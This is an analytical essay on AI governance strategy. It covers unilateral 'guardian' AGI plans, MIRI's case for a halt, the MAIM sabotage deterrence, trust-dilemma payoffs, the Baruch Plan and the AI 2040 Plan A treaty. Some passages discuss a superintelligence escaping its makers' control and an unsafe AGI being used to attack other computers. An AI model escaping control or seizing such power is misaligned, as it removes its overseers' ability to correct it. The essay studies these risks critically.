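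Suppose each holder of an AGI has a 1 per cent chance per month of attacking the others. With three holders, the chance that at least one attacks within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 per cent. With ten holders, it is about 70 per cent. A project that refuses to act for fear of doing harm may therefore leave the decision to somebody less careful. The essay suggests a collective pivotal act instead, which a small group of holders with similar values might carry out, especially if political pressure had prepared them for it. It also notes that the nuclear standoff is fairly similar and that humanity has survived it so far.

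However, rivals can also foresee this choice. If any laboratory with a guardian would have a compelling reason to use it, its competitors could be afraid without seeing a written plan. A promise never to use it would not reassure them much, because the laboratory would have the strongest reasons to break that promise when the guardian was ready. To avoid the harms Critch describes, a laboratory would have to give someone else real control over the decision beforehand, and it would then no longer be acting alone.

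In Critch's version of the argument for unilateral action, the group believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, but that belief may be wrong. If it is, the group will be using an unsafe AGI to attack the computers of people who might otherwise have helped to stop the AGI.

### Why MIRI's governance team prefers a halt

Barnett and Scher share Yudkowsky's pessimism about making superintelligence safe, and they consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds it soon. They conclude that governments should stop the race instead of trying to win it. In their agenda, they rate four courses by their own judgement, and the views are their team's, not those of MIRI as a whole. "Misuse" means malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with AI, and "bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

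| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Compared with private development, a national project reduces only the risk of misuse, because fewer people can access the models. It raises the risks of war and bad lock-in, and the risk of losing control remains high. By these ratings, putting the government in charge does not by itself reduce the danger that a guardian is meant to prevent.

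Barnett and Scher prefer a halt mainly because they think reliable alignment may take decades of research, while a national project would leave very little time for caution and make problems harder to notice. Their halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe. Because a halt lacked political support in 2025, they first ask for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. This would do much of what a guardian is meant to do without requiring a superhuman AI. Governments could build an off switch without agreeing on the risk of extinction, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

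However, the table makes the halt look better than it should, because its low ratings describe a world that has already achieved one. They don't include the risk of trying for a halt and failing, which is the outcome a supporter of the unilateral route would expect. Barnett and Scher do list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a disadvantage. They also admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, and that central control of computing power creates a major risk of authoritarian rule.

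A national project could still change course. If it had already absorbed the other American developers, the government would have fewer organisations to stop, and the project's staff could switch to designing technology to enforce a halt. But its leaders would first have to recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous, and Barnett and Scher list how leaders would recognise this among their most important unanswered questions. The leaders would then need the cooperation of countries that might have spent years preparing to stop them.

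## How rivals respond before the guardian is ready

Other countries can start preparing to stop a guardian as soon as they learn that someone is building it. They might steal the unfinished system, sabotage it, attack the data centres that run it, or hurry to finish an AGI of their own. Their choice depends on what they expect the guardian to do to them, and its builder has only limited influence over those expectations.

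### Why a guardian looks like a weapon

A guardian that can find and shut down a secret military project abroad can probably also find missile launchers and disable command networks. Even if the builder only wants to prevent dangerous AI, foreign governments cannot inspect its motives or be sure that its successors will share them. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes other states less safe.

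Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure a rival such as Russia. Uncertainty about the system's strength adds to the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and each might enter a war expecting to win.

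A rival that is considering whether to interfere has to compare the loss it would avoid with the cost of acting. Interfering is worthwhile if

*pqV* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the guardian will work if the rival leaves it alone, *V* is the loss the rival expects if it does, *q* is the chance that interference stops the project, and *C* is the expected cost of interfering, including the risk of war.

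Suppose the rival counts complete domination as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 150, and gives the guardian a 30 per cent chance of working. A cyberattack with a 50 per cent chance of stopping the guardian would avoid an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. Mounting the attack is a loss of 1, and its 5 per cent risk of war adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 150 = 7.5, so *C* is 8.5. Since this is less than 15, the rival attacks. Missile strikes with an 80 per cent chance of success would avoid an expected loss of 24, but their 40 per cent risk of war is an expected loss of 60, so the rival would not launch them.

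A promise that the guardian will close AGI projects and do nothing else can change the result if the rival believes it. If the rival were certain the promise was true, it might put *V* at only 20. The cyberattack would then avoid a loss of 3, and the rival would leave the project alone. But if the rival thought the promise had only an even chance of being true, *V* would be 60 and the cyberattack would avoid a loss of 9, slightly more than it costs.

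James Fearon, a political scientist writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AI could dominate a nuclear power. Disarming one would require an enormous number of things to go right in an operation the attacker could never rehearse. The defender could keep its command systems off computer networks, use decoys and choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons that agents had smuggled into the attacker's cities. Rivals would then have less to fear from a guardian, but it would also be unable to force a nuclear power to close its laboratories. If Fearon is wrong, the guardian might work, and rivals would have good reason to attack it. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so they might attack a guardian that could never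 have harmed them.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this kind of reasoning to argue against racing at all. They write about an American project to build superintelligence, but a state that built a guardian alone would be in much the same position. They accept the assumptions of those who support a race and work out what else those assumptions imply.

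The argument for racing to build superintelligence assumes, first, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Otherwise, coming second would be tolerable. Such an advantage would require a jump in military capability that undermines nuclear deterrence and is too sudden for other states to keep up with or interrupt. The argument also assumes that governments understand this advantage and act rationally to protect their own survival. If other governments did not understand superintelligence's importance, there would be nobody to race against.

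If both assumptions are true, however, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would know that attacking it might lead to nuclear war, but also that the United States wanted to avoid one. A limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories might therefore seem less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

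They consider three ways the United States could avoid this risk and reject them all. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry. It might keep its progress secret, but the project's energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might be so close that it expected to win and saw no need to attack, but then neither side would have time for safety.

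The assumptions also make losing control of the AI more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that a system able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers if it escaped, and that a sudden jump in ability would leave little time to adapt control methods. A race makes this worse by moving researchers from work on controlling AI to work on making it more capable.

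Even if the United States won the race and its superintelligence obeyed orders, the system could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. The company, project leader or security officials who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Because a race requires speed and secrecy, the public would have little chance to set limits first.

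This argument applies only to people who accept both assumptions. A government that expects large but gradual benefits from AI can compete for them without threatening anyone's survival, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to that. The argument is harder for a unilateral guardian builder to avoid, because its plan requires a machine that can overrule every other state.

### Stealing the unfinished guardian

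According to Katzke and Futerman, rivals can keep pace with the project if they can steal its research, but they have a stronger reason to attack if they cannot. Tight security also tends to concentrate the project at a few sites, where a single strike would do more damage, and it may discourage talented researchers from joining.

Theft is especially harmful to a guardian project because the thief can skip the slowest part of the work. In the example where conversion takes 21 months, a rival that copied the frontier model on the first day of conversion would have an AGI 21 months before the guardian was ready. The builder would have paid for the AGI and lost its whole lead. A stolen guardian would be harder to exploit, since the thief would also have to make it obey new orders.

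China might rather steal American AGI research than attack the projects producing it. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to spy on American research, let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. Sabotage would interrupt the research they were copying. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But China can afford to come second only if it can continue its own work afterward, and a guardian would prevent that. If the United States announced that it was building one, China could therefore decide to race or interfere when it had planned to do neither.

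### Why restraint depends on trust

Even governments that see the danger may race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to develop a superintelligence that it thinks has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, so it goes ahead. If it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5 per cent, it would hold back, even though its own technology would be just as risky.

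Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Their payoffs are below, with the builder's payoff first in each pair.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Builder holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Builder races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The states face a trust dilemma, in which each gets its highest payoff from mutual restraint (10), followed by racing alone (2), both racing (1) and holding back alone (0). Racing is a state's best choice only if its rival races, so two states have no reason to abandon either restraint or a race if each expects the other to continue. Many people assume instead that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is better than mutual restraint, so each state races whatever its rival does.

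The payoffs also determine how much a state must trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If a state gives its rival a probability *t* of holding back, it expects 10*t* from restraint and 2*t* + (1 − *t*) from racing. Restraint is better if *t* is more than one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *t* would have to be more than 50 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that an agreement could survive imperfect inspections, provided that governments see a race as disastrous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding shared dangers such as misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

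The figures are illustrative, and a guardian builder would probably reject one of them. It believes that its own system will be safe and that restraint will eventually break down, so it may value success at 12, above mutual restraint. The builder is then in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival is not. It will race whatever its rival does, and the rival, knowing this, will race too. One side's confidence is therefore enough to make restraint fail, leaving each side with 1 when both could have had 10.

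### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that cannot trust each other to hold back on AI could try to deter each other. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, others would disable its project, first by covert sabotage and then, if necessary, by open cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would make such a bid.

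MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction. Nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state stops the dangerous project before its owner can use it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM does not depend on reliably identifying an attacker, because the fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could prove who did it.

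In Tan's race model, a state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, so the more damage it would suffer in retaliation, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike. Tan thinks this restraint disappears with AGI, because the winner would dominate everyone and nobody could strike back. MAIM is meant to restore that restraint by making the threat earlier, while the leading project is still vulnerable.

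Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are very vulnerable today because they depend on fragile supply chains and on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most laboratories have lax security. They think the clearest activity to forbid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. They want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and agree on a ladder of responses. They also want states to let each other see what they are doing, and to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like preparation for a fight.

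A state cannot threaten a project it does not know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this problem is worse than MAIM's inventors admit. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show whether it is running a chatbot or an AI that is designing its own successor. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. Both points are true, but MAIM cannot deter a secret project until those inspections are in place.

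MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines, the limits whose violation would trigger sabotage, are unclear and hard to monitor. David Abecassis fears that an intelligence recursion could run its course within days or weeks, before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could choose an earlier limit. They add that deterrence does not need exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But laboratories hand research over to AI gradually, which is harder to recognise than a blackout, and MAIM sets no numerical threshold at which a foreign government should act.

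The threat of sabotage may also be too weak. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* also questions how effective attacks would be. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. If a project costs 1, success is worth 100 and sabotage fails 5 per cent of the time, the expected return is 5. To deter the project, rivals would have to make sabotage succeed more than 99 per cent of the time or add further punishment.

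Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to continue. Early sabotage would show that others were serious and force the state to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a project, but it partly abandons the claim that states would be too afraid to start one.

Protection can also make an eventual attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In the earlier example, suppose the guardian is nearly finished, so its chance of working has risen to 90 per cent, and better security has cut the chance that a cyberattack stops it to 10 per cent. A cyberattack now saves the rival a loss of 9 but causes it a loss of 8.5, a net gain of only 0.5. Missile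 strikes save it a loss of 72 and still cause it a loss of 60, a net gain of 12, so the rival now prefers the bombing it once ruled out.

Barnett and Scher describe a narrow workable range for laboratory security, which must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt the laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage brings a risk of war, but say that the attempt to build superintelligence creates this risk and MAIM only organises it. They seem right that governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed it as a policy. It is less certain that agreed rules would make sabotage safer, because the rules need cooperation from states that are threatening each other.

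### Whether sabotage would stop a guardian too

MAIM does not exempt a guardian. Other states would sabotage a project that threatened to dominate them, and a unilateral guardian has to dominate them in at least one respect. This is true even if its builder avoids an intelligence recursion by forbidding the system to improve itself quickly, as Goertzel does with his Nanny. The guardian could be exempt only if the other states agreed.

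A guardian may be easier to stop than a reckless project because it takes longer to finish. If sabotage has a 5 per cent chance of ruining the project in each month that the builder spends converting its AGI into a guardian, the chance of surviving 21 months is 0.95²¹, or about 34 per cent. A rival that runs its AGI as soon as it works avoids this extra risk. Sabotage would therefore be most likely to stop the most careful builder, unless other states deliberately spared it.

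Sabotage could also help the builder, since any delay to a rival adds to *D*. The builder with a four-month lead is 17 months short, which gives it a strong motive to attack first. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to others. Both motives would apply to a guardian builder. But the rival could retaliate in kind, and if each side delayed the other by the same amount, the builder would gain nothing.

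Mueller considers how a state could discourage attacks on its AI projects. It could protect them, but it would have to pay in advance and slow its own work, and attackers would look for whatever it left exposed. It could threaten to retaliate, but this works poorly if nobody can prove who was responsible. Or it could offer rivals inducements, such as technology sharing, that make leaving the projects alone more attractive than attacking them. For a guardian, the inducement would have to outweigh a rival's loss of its own AGI programme, so the builder would soon have to negotiate a treaty.

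Rivals could also make themselves harder to dominate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, regardless of who wins the AGI race. A rival that did this would have a smaller *V*, and so less reason to attack, but it would also be harder for the guardian to control.

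### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had sole possession of a weapon that it could have used to stop others from building their own. It tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The monopoly lasted just over four years, much longer than the leads of weeks or months in AI in 2026, but shorter than American officials had expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. As late as 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

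Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers copied it for their first test. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such help, so spies shortened the American monopoly by roughly two years. Spies could not shorten it much further, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors.

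Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. His proposal comes close to the case for a unilateral guardian, since he wanted to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent authority. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country it did not fully trust. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, urged the American ambassador in London to force a settlement on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

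The American government did not do so, partly because the bomb did not give it enough power. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon found that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. Many Americans also found the idea of starting a war repugnant, and the government first sought a United Nations agreement, the Baruch Plan. Officials who expected the monopoly to last into the 1950s saw less need to hurry.

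The Soviet Union responded with espionage and its own crash programme, as Katzke and Futerman would expect where spying is possible. It did not attack American bomb factories, but this is weak evidence that rivals would not attack a guardian, because Soviet bombers could hardly have reached the factories and had almost no chance of stopping production. A rival in 2026 can attack a data centre through a computer network, and both the United States and China already have nuclear weapons.

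The technologies also differ, so the effect of an AI lead is hard to judge from this case. A thief can copy a model's files without rebuilding the industry that produced them, although running them still takes chips. An AI might also improve its own design, which an atomic bomb cannot do, so a shorter lead could bring a larger advantage. The bomb was also poor at enforcing a ban, because the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union or keep bombing it to be sure that nobody there was building one. A guardian is supposed to make such enforcement easy. That would remove one reason the United States held back in the 1940s, and it would give a rival more reason to act before the guardian was ready.

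## Getting an international mandate in time

Rivals would have much less reason to sabotage a guardian they had authorised. A mandate from the main powers would also give the builder the delay *D* that a lead of a few months cannot provide, but only if it takes effect before any of the parties has an unrestrained AGI.

### What a mandate has to settle

A unilateral builder can decide alone what its guardian does. The parties to a mandate have to answer four questions together:

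1. Whose consent is indispensable?
2. What may the guardian do?
3. Who commands it?
4. What does each party give up first?

The guardian's powers determine how much the parties risk. A guardian allowed only to close AGI projects threatens a government less than one that can also enter military sites, run chip factories and punish officials. But if the guardian is not allowed to enter military sites, a government that wants a secret AGI project will put the project there.

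Sharing command of the guardian is especially awkward with only two main parties. If the United States and China must both approve every intervention, the guardian can never act against either, because neither would vote to close its own project. If a majority decides, they need a third party to break ties, and they may not find one that both trust. They could agree on the rules beforehand and let the guardian enforce them without further votes, but each would then be vulnerable to a guardian it could not stop.

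The order of concessions matters because whoever stops first gives the other side time to pull ahead. Negotiators can reduce this risk by dividing the concessions into steps. If each side gives up something worth 100 in ten equal steps, and checks after each step that the other has done the same, a cheat gains only about 10 before the other side notices. This could work for computing power, since the parties can place one data centre at a time under inspection. It works less well for the guardian because, even if the parties limited its authority to a few projects at first, a machine able to close any project would already exist.

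### Why the United States and China come first

Most proposals begin with the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes an agreement that starts with these two and eventually includes every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the few companies able to design or manufacture AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of them. Together the two powers could pressure everyone else. If either refused, an agreement would restrain only the other and its allies.

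Other countries could stay out of the agreement for a while without ruining the plan. Suppose one of them has a hundredth of the leader's computing power, and the computing power needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, as in MIRI's median estimate. By the earlier formula, that country could match the leader's present models after ln 100 / ln 16 years, or about 20 months. Turning an AGI into a guardian takes 21 months in the first example, so the country would catch up to those models a month before the guardian was ready. If the main powers stopped publishing their methods and the requirement fell only fourfold a year, catching up would take 40 months. The two powers could therefore start alone, but they would have to bring in other capable countries within a year or two.

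Russia and the other nuclear powers also matter because a guardian might be unable to force them to comply, even if they have few AI chips. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

Alexander expects the remaining countries to become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Those benefits might be enough to get them to cooperate with a slowdown. Accepting a guardian with power over their laboratories and perhaps their armies would be a larger concession, and they might want a real vote in return.

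### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for giving one international body control of a dangerous technology is the 1946 American plan for atomic energy. Advisers to the State Department, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, published the report behind it in March. They doubted that inspectors alone could stop countries from turning a civilian nuclear industry into a weapons programme, so they proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. It would also do its own research, because inspectors who fell behind might not recognise a new way to make a bomb. A guardian would have to keep up with AI research for the same reason.

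Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the American case, put the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only once the system of control was working.

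Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a draft convention that reversed the order. The parties would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would then pass laws to punish violators on its own territory, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their vetoes.

Only the United States had bombs, so the order of inspection and disarmament decided which country bore the risk. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a foreign authority and given up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Under Gromyko's terms, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, and in July, while the commission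 debated, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll.

On 30 December the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet consent, but the Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its own bomb the next year. Baruch's demand about the veto gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse. But he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he might have refused any terms that left him without a bomb.

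An American proposal for a guardian could meet the same objection, because China would have to stop its projects while the United States kept the most advanced AI. It would also face a problem that Baruch did not, because his authority could have started with existing mines and plants, whereas a guardian requires someone to build an AGI first. That party would have to continue the forbidden work while everyone else stopped, and the others would have to believe that it was building what it promised.

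### Treaties and forecasts

Later arms agreements succeeded, but most took years. The table gives the time from the first formal talks, or from the first American draft for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, until each agreement took effect. The last column shows when a mandate would take effect if talks began in January 2027 and the process took as long.

| Agreement | Talks began | In force | Time taken | Same time from January 2027 |
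|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, limiting American and Soviet missile defences | November 1969 | October 1972 | just under 3 years | late 2029 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | about 4½ years | mid-2031 |
| START I, reducing American and Soviet nuclear weapons | June 1982 | December 1994 | about 12½ years | mid-2039 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will do all AI research and development by the end of 2028. None of these schedules is fast enough to meet that date, and only the ABM Treaty's is fast enough for Plan A, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which would leave enough time for all three. But that survey is three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

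Technology also changes during negotiations. The United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, during the talks that produced the ABM Treaty, and the 1972 agreements did not limit them. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly finish a text that covers models already out of date.

The agreement then has to last. Alexander notes that the START treaties held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A 21-month conversion would only just fit into that time, even if the builder started on the first day. Plan A needs an agreement that lasts much longer than two years.

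### The deal in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* presents its recommendation as a story. In it, the American government makes wise choices throughout, while other governments act as the writers think they would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when it suits them. The United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

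Kokotajlo lists four principles for the deal. The parties buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself, and they make AI research public. They let other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly. They also keep the progress reversible, so that a collapse of the deal would return everyone to roughly where they started.

In the story, the two governments first declare their computing power and halt new training. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the ban on large-scale AI research lasts about six months in 2029. After long negotiations, existing companies resume training under inspection and below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that companies must publish their algorithms but not the finished models. In the mid-2030s, the parties pause again when AIs are about as capable as the best human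 experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

The American government joins the deal because, after a series of alarming new models, it believes that it has lost control and that slowing down alone would give China the lead. China has similar fears, and since it is losing the race, an enforced tie would suit it. The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to oppose the deal because it would deny them power they would otherwise gain.

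Each country regulates its own companies and the other countries check what it is doing, with no international regulator in charge. Disputes go to the countries' leaders. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to the ban on condition that it applies to both sides.

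A LessWrong critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is only half an agreement, because governments usually sign treaties to get a fairer or more predictable procedure than a contest of strength, and this deal lacks one. The critic doubts that the omission is an accident, since a procedure that the United States would accept would tend to be unacceptable to China. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better idea, and still thought the loose arrangement a big improvement on having none. A slowdown might survive with such a loose arrangement, because the leaders can settle disputes one at a time, but a guardian needs its instructions before anyone switches it on.

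The deal's main protection against cheating is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China puts its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could quickly seize them, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, within China's reach. If the deal collapses, each side destroys its own machines to keep them from the other. Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers made a related proposal in 1946, to spread atomic plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

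This protection is necessary because a failed deal could leave the world worse off. Kokotajlo estimates that if the race restarted after some years, it might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a fast and fatal takeoff was nearly certain anyway, the extra computing power hardly matters. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented a fast takeoff, the failed deal could cause one. The LessWrong critic also warns that a country whose economy relied less on AI might destroy everyone's data centres to gain an advantage. A government would also have to judge whether an AI project was dangerous from the opinions of experts who often disagree, whereas it can use radar to confirm that missiles are in the air.

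It is also unclear whether both countries would sign. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. China might also see less need for an agreement than the story assumes. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. In that case, they might give up AGI in return for few concessions, or they might doubt that an American AGI was dangerous enough to justify such intrusive inspections.

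The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

### Whether Plan A includes a guardian

Plan A includes nothing like a guardian until about 2040. Until then, governments, inspectors and the threat of losing data centres hold back dangerous projects. In Alexander's account, once people are very sure that their AIs share human values, they give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. It also has the final say if someone tries to break the deal.

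These AIs would do part of a guardian's job, but only after a decade of research under a working agreement. Goertzel wanted his Nanny to provide the time for that research, while Plan A relies on a treaty. This avoids the bootstrapping problem, but it assumes that governments can hold rivals back for ten years without a guardian. Governments able to do that would need a guardian mainly to keep the peace when the treaty eventually weakened.

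### Where the talks stood in December 2026

*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails earlier in 2026 but signed nothing. They met again in Washington in September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI.

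Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents the two governments would report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that in mid-November it was still unclear whether the channel was operating. A working channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit anyone's research.

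Before the next round, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

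No written statement from the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. If the two governments took the principle seriously, it would restrict a guardian too, because an AI that disabled a secret military laboratory by itself would be starting a major operation without human approval. Somebody would have to approve the action, and the government that owned the laboratory would want a veto, which was also the issue in the quarrel of 1946.

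On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a real change from his position in September, but KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. In Shenzhen that week he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would surely include an international guardian. He has also said that the United States must not let China take the lead. A mandate would require him to stop American projects that he wants to win, which he could avoid if the guardrails were only shared testing standards that slow nobody down.

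The White House accord that six American technology companies signed in September is even further from a mandate. It is voluntary and includes no Chinese company. On 3 December the signatories promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement that the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). They also promised a timetable for monitoring whether their models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. These measures could make American laboratories safer, and foreign inspectors might one day use the audit records, but the companies did not promise to stop building more powerful models.

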